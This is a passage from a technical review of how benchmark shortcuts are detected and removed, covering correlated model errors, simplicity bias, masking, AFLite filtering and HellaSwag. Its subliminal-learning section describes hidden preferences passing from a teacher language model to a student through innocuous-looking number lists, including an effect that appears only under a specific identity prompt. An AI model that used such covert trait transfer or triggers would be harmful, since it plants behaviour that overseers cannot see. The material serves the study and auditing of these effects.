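| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Lower correlation does not always mean many fewer shared errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and pairs from different families accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, the different-family pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims and r is the correlation, the rate of shared errors is

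p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each wrongly accept a quarter of the false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept only from 13.0% to 11.1%, because both would accept 6.25% even if their errors were independent.

### How many independent models does a set contain?

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough answer. If n measurements are equally noisy and each pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one measurement. The average of m independent measurements would have 1/m times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

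m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent models (10/(1 + 9 × 0.6)). Adding more hardly helps, because the count can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.67 here. The 66 ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues compared had an error consistency of roughly 0.6, which is close to the correlation when accuracies are similar. By this formula, they count as about 1.65 independent models.

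*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families that judged natural language inference items. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they counted as 2.18 independent models. On MultiNLI items, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the vote fell short of what independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have achieved, and that differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, so this estimate may miss items that are hard only for models.

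In Kohli's study, 51% of the models' answers on the items that all nine got wrong were also "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. Words such as "nobody" and "never" are known clues to contradiction in this dataset, so the models may have shared a shortcut. Or they may have applied the label more broadly than the annotators did. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

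The effective number is limited because the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together, as Chen proved. For example, three models could each be wrong on half the items in two datasets. In the first dataset, either none or exactly two of them are wrong on each item. In the second, either exactly one or all three are wrong. If the possible combinations are equally common within each dataset, every pair has a correlation of zero in both, and the formula gives three independent models. But all three are wrong on none of the items in the first dataset and on a quarter of the items in the second.

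Chen found a real gap of this kind among 67 models. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a calculation based on all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The formula also doesn't show which shortcuts a set can detect, because it measures only how much evidence the models' agreement provides. One restricted model's success doesn't depend on agreement. If a model that sees only the answer options clearly beats chance, that result still holds when nine similar models fail to do so.

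### Shortcuts that need outside knowledge or memory

A model trained from scratch on the dataset can't find some shortcuts, however flexible it is, because it can learn only regularities that recur in the training items. Suppose a benchmark asks about the colours of 1,000 objects in photographs, each object appears only once, and the question about the fire engine is in the test data. Nothing in the other 999 questions indicates that fire engines are usually red, so a text-only model trained from scratch can't do much better than naming the most common colour. A language model that has already read about fire engines can answer "red" without the photograph, but an audit that used only the first model would miss this shortcut.

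MMMU appears to be a real case of this, while the regularities in VSI-Bench's templates show up mainly when a model trains on its questions. An auditor needs both kinds of model because each can find shortcuts the other misses.

Memorised test items are a more extreme case. A public benchmark's questions and answers may end up in language models' training text. A model could then recall an answer without the ability being tested or even relevant general knowledge. A model trained from scratch on the benchmark's training items has never seen the test items, so it cannot reveal this problem.

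Comparing models' errors doesn't necessarily reveal that they have all memorised an answer, because they would also all get it right if they were able to work it out. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 forecasting questions. They answered some with near-certainty, which suggests that those outcomes were in their training data. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77 on all the questions and 0.78 on the 414 left after removing suspected leaks.

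New items of the same type are a better test if they appeared after the model's training data ends. General knowledge still helps on these items, but memorised answers do not. Researchers have to check the dates for each model, since a question that is new to an older model may be in a recent model's training data.

### Composing a model set

The best starting point is a list of the ways in which a model could succeed without the intended ability, with at least one model for each. For a multiple-choice benchmark with images, a reasonable first set would be:

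| Model | What it receives | Trained on the benchmark? | What its success would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | Options | Yes | Clues in how people or software wrote the options |
| Small language model | Question and options | Yes | Regularities across questions and answers |
| Strong language model | Question and options | No | Outside knowledge or memorised items |
| Image-language model | Image and options | Yes | The image gives away the answer without the question |
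| Image-language model | Everything | No | Baseline for the last model |
| Same image-language model | Everything | Yes | Its gain over the baseline may include shortcuts |

The four restricted models come first because their results are the easiest to interpret. For instance, clues in the options will also help the models that receive the question or the image, so the options-only score shows how much of those models' success the clues alone can explain.

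Among flexible models, it makes sense to vary the training data and objective before adding architectures. For photographs, a convolutional network trained on the benchmark and a model like CLIP that was not trained on it would probably be more informative together than five networks trained on the same labels. Another architecture is worth adding if its design, such as its positional encoding, gives a specific reason to think it can or cannot use some feature. Training at least one model twice from different starting values also helps, because the disagreement between the two copies shows how much of the difference between other models could be chance.

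With language models, error patterns caused by the test's format may look like shortcuts in the dataset. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined the errors of 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, largely due to one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. It also found that using the same example questions in every prompt, or the same random seed, could create patterns in a single model's errors. An auditor should therefore rotate the answer options and vary the prompts.

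The auditor should measure the correlations between models on the benchmark itself instead of inferring variety from the models' names. If adding another flexible model barely raises the effective number, the time is better spent on a new restriction, such as hiding the part of the question that names the object.

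## Which shortcuts do all the models miss?

Models with different architectures, sizes and training methods can still all miss a shortcut. One cause is masking, in which every model uses an easier shortcut and doesn't need the harder one. Another is that only models closely related to the one that generated the data may be able to detect a signal in it. Adding more architectures does little to solve either problem.

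### An easy shortcut can hide another

Suppose a dataset contains 500 photographs of toy cars and 500 of toy trucks, and its designers want to test whether a model can recognise their shapes. All the cars are red and all the trucks are blue. The background is a carpet for 475 of the cars and 25 of the trucks, and a table for the rest. Colour therefore predicts the label every time, and background predicts it 95% of the time. The dataset and its results are invented.

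A convolutional network and a transformer both learn to use colour and score 100%. Comparing them photograph by photograph reveals nothing, because neither makes a mistake. Both are right about all 50 toys on unusual backgrounds, so even an auditor who suspects the background would be misled into thinking it has no influence.

The auditor then uses software to recolour a random half of the toys in each class, so that colour no longer predicts the label, and retrains the models. Later, the auditor cuts out the toys and pastes them onto carpets and tables at random.

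| Model | Original photographs | Colour balanced | Colour and background balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 96% | 81% |
| Transformer | 100% | 95% | 63% |

After the auditor balances colour, the two networks still appear to perform very well, but nearly all their errors are on toys with unusual backgrounds. The auditor can see the background shortcut only after removing the colour shortcut.

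The networks behaved reasonably on the original photographs. Colour alone provides the full 1 bit of usable information and background alone provides 0.71 bits, but background adds nothing for a model that already uses colour. A restricted model given only the background, with the toy cut out, would have scored 95% from the start. However, someone has to think of cutting out the toy, and a restricted model that still has access to colour will miss the background shortcut just as the flexible models did.

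### Networks neglect harder features even when they would help

Real networks even ignore features that would make them more accurate. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed this using artificial data with features ranked by simplicity. A single threshold on the simplest feature separates the two classes. Along the harder features, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so a model needs several thresholds.

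Shah and colleagues found that when every feature predicted the label perfectly, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the simplest one. Shuffling the values of all the harder features between items didn't change the networks' answers, while shuffling the simple feature lowered their accuracy to chance. The networks ignored 249 harder features when one simple feature was available. Without the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of items learned the harder features and reached 100% accuracy, so the architecture and the amount of data had both been sufficient to learn them.

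They then made the simple feature unreliable, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the harder features still allowed 100%. Fully connected networks again used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. Trying many combinations of learning rate, batch size and other training settings did not help. Combining several independently trained networks did not help either, because the combination still ignored all the harder features. Using several networks with the same bias therefore does not protect against masking.

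Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to have very large differences in simplicity, and they only conjecture that the results apply more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) addresses part of this concern. It rigorously defines the bias and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer.

Simplicity is only one of the things that make a feature easy to use. Hermann and colleagues distinguish how reliable a feature is (its predictivity) from how easy it is to extract (its availability). They built datasets with two features and changed availability either by making one feature's values larger or by passing the feature through layers of a random network, so that a model would have to undo the transformation.

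A model should put some weight on a shortcut that really does help to predict the labels, so reliance alone isn't evidence of a bias. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each model with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data:

shortcut bias = the model's reliance on the shortcut − the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

In one experiment, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's values were 64 times as large. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and this bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models had little bias, but adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function produced it. Using some approximations, Hermann and colleagues also proved that very wide networks with one hidden layer and a common nonlinear function (ReLU) always rely more on the more available feature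 when both features are equally predictive, while linear networks have no such bias.

In photographs, a feature's availability may depend partly on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on its colour, even if the square's colour was more reliable. This may be one reason networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. In bird photographs, making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat.

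These results are a reason to include a linear model in the set, since it may use a small, faint feature that deeper networks neglect. But it can't detect a shortcut that exists only in a combination of features, such as the positions of the stars and moons. It also would not have helped with the toys, because the background adds no information beyond colour.

### Different architectures prefer the same cues

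Masking would be less of a problem if each architecture preferred a different feature. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this with simple drawings of shapes in which colour, size, shape and orientation all matched the label perfectly in training. In the test images, the cues varied independently, so a network's answers showed which cue it had learned.

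On drawings, a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer all preferred colour by a wide margin. The fully connected network and the transformer used almost only colour, while the ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age, though less strongly. When Scimeca and colleagues left out the preferred cue, the models used the next one instead, which was size for the drawings and gender for the faces.

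The same cue came first in every architecture here, although architectures differ in how strongly they rely on a planted shortcut such as a white square. Different starting values made little difference over ten runs. Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of each cue, which they estimated from the size of the smallest ResNet that could learn it. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 parameters could not fully learn orientation. They argue that far more of a network's possible parameter settings produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

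The face experiment also gave an unplanned example of the auditor's problem. Ethnicity, gender and age together could not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on images where the cues agreed, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a shortcut nobody had labelled.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

When a dataset has several shortcuts, removing one or training models to avoid it can make them rely more on the others. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* tested this with UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images in which a model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car against a city or country background, next to a city or country object. In training, 95% of the city cars have a city background and 95% have a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have country backgrounds and country objects,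 such as cows, at the same rates.

An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 97.6% of images with the same mix as the training data. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both pointed to the wrong class. The other rows are for group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the groups of images where the model does worst and needs labels for the shortcut to form those groups.

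| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

With labels only for the background, the network relied less on the background and more than twice as much on the object. With labels only for the object, the reverse happened. Another method, SUBG, discards images until the labelled groups are equally large, much like balancing the leaf dataset by deleting red maples. With object labels, it eliminated the drop caused by a misleading object, but the drop caused by a misleading background rose from 15.4 points to 60.2. Losing data may explain part of this rise, because balancing leaves only about a tenth of the training images, and a network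 trained on so few may depend more on easy cues. It can't be the whole explanation, because group DRO keeps all the images and shows the same pattern.

The first row also shows why changing one suspected shortcut at a time is a poor test. Accuracy drops by 15.3 points when one shortcut is misleading and by 11.2 when the other is, which suggests moderate reliance on each. But when both are misleading, accuracy falls to 28.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When only one is misleading, the other often still leads to the right answer.

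The network also learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the training data, its answers on balanced images matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. Some methods use the behaviour of a partly trained model to predict which images contain a shortcut, and in this experiment the shortcut they caught depended on when training stopped. An auditor could save copies of each model at several stages of training and compare their errors, which would add some variety to the set with almost no extra work.

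The evidence from real photographs is weaker. The same paper retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on restyled images to make it rely less on texture. This reduced the drop on images with altered texture from 69.4 to 64.0 points. Across all 1,000 classes, the harm done by adding a watermark to the test images hardly changed (25.9 points against 25.4). The watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, which may suggest a stronger shortcut, but ImageNet has only 50 test photographs of cartons, so the difference is three photographs.

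The watermark is better evidence that models with different training data can share a shortcut. Many cartons in ImageNet's training set carry Chinese watermarks, but none in its test set do, so the shortcut could not raise any model's score on the ordinary test. The ResNet-50 got only 48% of cartons right, compared with 76% of images overall. Versions of CLIP that had not trained on ImageNet also became 12 to 16 points better at recognising cartons when the researchers added a watermark, probably because web pictures of cartons often have watermarks too.

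Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, found the same effect in language tasks. They planted two shortcuts in each dataset: a particular word, and a match between words in an item's two sentences. They trained BERT, an older language model, to avoid the word, as if they didn't know about the match. In a task about synonyms and antonyms, giving less weight to items with the word reduced the agreement between the word and the model's answers from 90.2% to 48.6%, where 50% means no influence. Agreement with the matching shortcut rose from 75.0% to 99.9%, and accuracy on items without either shortcut stayed at about 67%.

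The model switched more when the task was harder. On a task it could learn, comparing the first numbers in two sequences, agreement with the second shortcut rose only from 53.4% to 59.0%. On a commonsense task that it never learned, agreement rose from 72.7% to 100%. One of the three training methods, which makes the model less confident on items with the known shortcut, slightly reduced reliance on the second shortcut in three of the six tasks, although Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase in reliance as consistent.

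Because of this switch, a model trained to avoid the known shortcut is a good candidate for finding the next one, provided that the auditor examines its new errors and doesn't treat its lower reliance on the first shortcut as proof of success. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* also presents a training method that reduced reliance on both shortcuts in UrbanCars, but it alters each type of shortcut in the training images, so somebody must already know what the shortcuts are.

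### Training models to disagree

Some methods try to get past the easiest feature without a list of suspects. In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2023), a very small network learns the task first. A larger network then trains on the same items, but each item counts in proportion to

w = 1 − p,

where p is the probability that the small network gave to the correct label. Items that the small network finds easy therefore have little influence. This reduced the larger network's reliance on planted shortcuts, at a small cost in accuracy on ordinary test images.

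Dagaev and colleagues planted those shortcuts in 30% of the training images, so most images had none. In the toy dataset, the small network would classify all 1,000 photographs with near certainty, so every weight would be close to zero. We could learn little about the background from the remaining differences between the weights. The method also relies on all shortcuts being simple, so it may have no effect on a harder one.

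Another approach is to train several models together and penalise them for giving related answers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this with a method called DivDis, which uses one network with several output layers, or heads, that each make their own prediction. All the heads learn from the labelled training data. The method also needs unlabelled images from a different source, in which features that always occurred together in training sometimes occur separately. For the toys, these could be photographs that include red trucks and blue cars.

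If fᵢ is head number i, DivDis minimises

Σᵢ E(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ M(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

E is the head's error on the labelled data. M is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, meaning how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. R keeps a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled image, by comparing its overall mix of answers with an expected mix. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. Written out, the middle term is

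M(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

where the sum runs over every pair of answers a and b that the two heads can give.

Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain red and blue toys on carpets and tables in all four combinations equally often. Two heads that both use colour always give the same answer, so M is 1 bit. If one head uses colour and the other uses background, each pair of answers occurs a quarter of the time and M is 0. A head that always gave the opposite of the colour head's answer would disagree with it on every photograph, but M would still be 1 bit. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because a head that reverses another's answers is using the same feature.

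DivDis chooses between the heads using the correct labels for the images on which they disagree most, usually 16 of them. An auditor doesn't need to choose a head, because the images on which the heads disagree are already the evidence. If one head predicted "car" for a set of red trucks on carpets and the other predicted "truck", that would be a strong hint of a shortcut.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains the models one after another instead. The first model, h₁, learns in the usual way. The second, h₂, minimises

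L(h₂, x, y) + α A(h₁, h₂, x̃),

where L is its error on a training item x with label y, A is a penalty for agreeing with the first model on an image x̃ from another source, and α sets the size of the penalty. Repeating this could in principle uncover one feature after another.

Both methods depend heavily on the extra images. More photographs from the original toy collection would contain no red trucks, so the models would have few images to disagree on. An auditor who doesn't know the shortcuts can't be sure that a new source separates them. Lee and colleagues also note that the heads won't differ if only one rule fits the training data well. This is a problem even in the toy example, because a head that uses the background gets 5% of the training photographs wrong, and the error term pushes it back towards colour. Whether it ends up using the background depends on λ₁. Two heads can also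 use two different shortcuts, so disagreement doesn't mean that either has learned the intended feature.

### Signals that only some models can read

All of these methods look for features that at least one model in the set could learn. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that some signals in machine-generated data affect one model strongly and another hardly at all. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, told a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as owls, and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a second copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

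van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered lists per teacher and five training runs per student. A control student trained on lists from a teacher without the special instruction. The effect appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, although three of the ten animals (elephant, dog and tiger) became less popular after training. It was larger for politicians. The Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a teacher that favoured Trump did so in about 78%.

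The researchers also trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers available, to tell the lists of a panda-loving teacher from the control lists. It reached an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. An auditor who used only that classifier would have found nothing. A more flexible classifier might have done better, so this result doesn't show that every other model would miss the signal.

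The effect depends on which model receives the data. van der Weijden and colleagues found a smaller effect in Gemma 3 and almost none in Ministral, even though each student learned from a teacher of its own kind. Cloud and colleagues had concluded that teacher and student must share a base model for the effect to occur, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between different base models. Transfer between different models is easier in a related experiment where the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers. Feng and colleagues' results fit the explanation that those answers still contain traces of the preference, which people and other language models can often find by reading them. An ordinary model set could detect such traces.

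Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common training method that keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small added adapter. In its experiments, the effect was strongest for medium-sized adapters and disappeared when all the parameters were trained. Feng and colleagues dispute this explanation. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that the smallest adapters worked best. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. Larger adapters also acquired the preference when Feng and colleagues penalised large changes to the parameters, and training all the parameters worked with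 far more data. The adapter is therefore unlikely to be the cause in itself. Feng and colleagues suggest that all these conditions favour simpler solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is the simpler solution here.

Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, and began each training example with a sentence identifying the student as ChatGPT. With one adapter size, the student mentioned wolves in 95.7% of its answers when the test question began with the same sentence, but in 0.7% when the sentence identified it as Qwen. An audit that used the wrong opening sentence would have missed the effect. Testing for the wrong trait can also mislead. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that number lists often make a student favour traits related to the teacher's, as well as the teacher's own trait.

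None of these experiments involved a benchmark, and a hidden preference for wolves is not a shortcut, because it doesn't help a model predict labels. A benchmark is at risk when an item's source correlates with the correct answer, as with the COVID-19 X-rays. If the wrong options that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro contain traces that models from the same family detect more easily than others do, an options-only model from another family would underestimate the shortcut. Researchers could test this by training options-only models from several families, including the one that generated the text, and comparing their scores. This may no longer be possible for MMLU-Pro, since van der Weijden and colleagues report that OpenAI has stopped offering the GPT-4-series training that Cloud and colleagues used.

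## Can a dataset be cleaned by removing what the models solve?

The leaf researchers could delete the red maples because they had worked out that colour was the shortcut. Many benchmark designers skip that step and delete the examples a model predicts easily, assuming that a shortcut makes them easy. Researchers call this adversarial filtering. It makes a benchmark harder for the models of the day but doesn't necessarily leave fewer shortcuts in it.

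### How AFLite works

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is a general version of the method. Researchers first used it to build WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then gave it a theoretical basis and applied it to existing benchmarks. Ideally, a designer would find the subset of the data, of at least some minimum size n, on which a chosen family of classifiers has the lowest accuracy on held-out items. Finding it exactly would mean comparing an exponential number of subsets, so AFLite approximates it:

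1. Train a large network on a small part of the dataset (10% for SNLI) and don't use that part again.
2. Run every other item through the network once and store its representation, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its answer. These lists stay fixed from here on.
3. Choose t items at random, train a linear classifier on their representations, and let it predict the labels of the remaining items. Do this for m different random splits.
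4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
5. Delete the k items with the highest scores, but none with a score below a threshold τ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on what is left. Stop after a round in which fewer than k items reach the threshold, or when only n items remain.

For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues used 64 splits with 50,000 training items each, deleted up to 10,000 items per round and set a threshold of 0.75.

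Training new classifiers in every round keeps the deletions from going too far. If the leaf researchers deleted all 700 photographs that their colour-only model got right, only the 300 green maples would remain, and a model could score 100% by always answering "maple". Retrained classifiers stop succeeding once colour no longer predicts the label, so the researchers would stop deleting photographs at that point.

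### One round with ten leaves

Suppose the dataset has ten leaves, and the stored representations capture colour well and outline less well. The researchers make ten splits, each with four leaves for training and six held out, which gives 60 predictions. The threshold is 0.75, and each round can delete up to five leaves. The results are invented.

| Leaf | Times held out | Times right | Score | Outcome |
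|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red maple | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | Deleted |
| Red maple | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | Deleted |
| Red maple, blurred | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | Kept |
| Green maple, clear outline | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | Deleted |
| Green maple, folded | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | Kept |
| Green oak | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | Deleted |
| Green oak | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | Deleted |
| Green oak | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | Kept |
| Green oak | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | Kept |
| Red oak | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | Kept |

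Six leaves reach the threshold, and the round removes the five with perfect scores. Colour predicted the right label for seven of the original ten leaves and predicts it for three of the remaining five, so the shortcut is weaker. But the round also removes a green maple. Its colour predicted the wrong label, so the classifiers probably recognised its outline, which is what the dataset is supposed to test. The folded maple, which a person might also get wrong, stays in the dataset.

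AFLite is therefore safest when the linear classifiers can use the shortcut but not the intended feature. Le Bras and colleagues created this situation with artificial data in which the two classes formed concentric rings, which no linear classifier can separate. For 75% of the points, extra features also revealed the class. In the version with the widest gap between the rings, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. The accuracy of a nonlinear classifier that could learn the rings fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

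### What a lower score means

Nobody knows in advance which features of a real photograph a linear classifier can use. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet to 40% of its size using EfficientNet-B7, then one of the strongest image networks. The accuracy of the same type of network fell nearly 21 points, from 84.4% on the original benchmark to 63.5% on the filtered one. Training on a random 40% of the images gave 78.8%, so less training data may explain 5 or 6 of those points.

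Deleting easy images for any reason lowers the score, so the rest of the fall does not measure removed shortcuts. The network had classified 84.4 of every 100 test images correctly. If a filter deleted 60 of those correct ones, 24.4 correct answers would remain among 40 images, or 61%. The comparison is rough because Le Bras and colleagues also retrained the network, and the test set may have shrunk by a different proportion. Still, a fall of this size could occur in a dataset with no shortcuts.

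Human scores help distinguish between the two explanations, because people haven't learned a benchmark's word statistics. Le Bras and colleagues calculated the human scores for SNLI from the labels of five annotators per item.

| | Full SNLI | Random sample of the training data | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, premise and hypothesis | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
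| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

After filtering, human scores fell by about 10 points, a third of RoBERTa's drop. Part of the fall must therefore come from losing items that were easy for good reasons, or from keeping items with doubtful labels. The published examples include both. In one deleted item, a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." In one kept item, an older gentleman is speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis that a man is giving a speech is labelled undecided. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the method may remove genuinely easy examples.

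The hypothesis-only score fell by 23.5 points, which suggests that filtering removed many clues. It is hard to say how many remain, because the filtered data contain many more undecided items than contradictions, so always choosing the most common label would also beat 33.3%.

HANS, a separate test for reliance on shared words, provides better evidence that filtering removes real shortcuts. The hardest items for models that rely on shared words are those where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. On one group of these items, RoBERTa scored 94.1% after training on 182,000 filtered SNLI items, 88.4% after training on all 550,000, and 56.6% after training on a random 182,000. Training on the filtered items would hardly have helped here if the filter had deleted only valid easy items. The benefit was much smaller for images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually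 difficult photographs, EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% after training on filtered data and 8.5% after training on a random sample of the same size, but 20.6% after training on the full set.

### SWAG, HellaSwag and the next model

A filter can remove only the clues that its model detects, so a stronger model may find others. This happened to SWAG, a benchmark in which a model is given a video caption and the start of the next one, and must choose the real ending from four. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used a language model to generate 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. They then trained an ensemble of four simple models to tell real endings from generated ones, replaced the generated endings it identified with ones it misclassified as real, and repeated this until its accuracy was close to chance. The four models used only stylistic features, such as length, word choice and short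 phrases. Crowd workers checked the resulting questions.

The best model at the time scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for people. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle clues probably remained, and BERT soon reached 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%, more than the previous best model had scored on the complete questions.

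Much of the problem came from the language model that wrote the endings. When the researchers filtered its endings again using BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT, accuracy levelled off at about 75%. Filtering could not lower it further because even the best candidates differed noticeably from human writing. When GPT, a newer language model, wrote the endings, accuracy fell below 30%.

For HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, researchers used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them, and added how-to articles from WikiHow. People scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. The researchers extrapolated from existing models and estimated that reaching human level through more pretraining alone would take over 100,000 years on one graphics processor, unless algorithms or hardware improved. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that a model had reached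 93% by 2021. The paper describes this cycle as an arms race between datasets and models, and lists similar jumps on four other benchmarks.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a score of 93% means the models had learned commonsense reasoning. For the paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, checked all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. It found grammatical errors or typos in the correct ending of 24.1% of the questions and in at least one wrong ending of 68.6%. It also judged that 85.1% of the questions had completely implausible wrong endings, such as one recommending "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. Filtering with BERT-Large in 2019 had not removed these endings, but current models can easily reject them.

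When Chizhov and colleagues removed the text before the endings in HellaSwag, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same on average, and 18% of the questions were answered correctly by all ten models tested. The text helped Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters), which scored about 84% with it and 62% without it, where chance is 25%. HellaSwag scores therefore seem to reflect both some understanding of the text and an ability to spot bad writing.

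Another round of filtering wouldn't easily fix HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues warn that removing the faulty questions would eliminate most of those based on video captions and leave mainly WikiHow tutorials, a much narrower test. WinoGrande did better in their audit. Gemma 3 scored 49.8% without seeing the question, about the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute this to WinoGrande's one-word answers, which leave little room for clues, so the score isn't evidence that AFLite cleaned the dataset.

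### The filtering model affects the ranking

Filtering can also make comparisons between models unfair. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 items right, and their errors are independent. If a designer deletes every item that the first model solves, the first scores 0% on the remaining 20 and the second still scores 80%, although they were equally accurate on the full set.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models and four datasets. They filtered only the evaluation items, using AFLite with each model in turn, and then tested all 18 models on every filtered set. Filtering with stronger models generally led to lower scores for all the models. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored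 above 45% (chance is about 33%).

The models' ranking also changed from one filter to another. Some of this change is probably noise, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places. But noise should move models both up and down. When Phang and colleagues filtered with a model's own pretrained version, that model almost always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) classifies such comparisons as circular analysis, because the same models' outputs determine both the items and the scores.

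Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model that filtered it, because the filtering puts that model at a disadvantage. Testing a different model avoids the worst of this, though a model that makes similar errors to the filter may still be disadvantaged. They suggest that filtering with several different models might make the rankings fairer. They also found that the stronger the filtering model, the more the human annotators had disagreed about the labels of the remaining items, a problem that using several models wouldn't solve. Those items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

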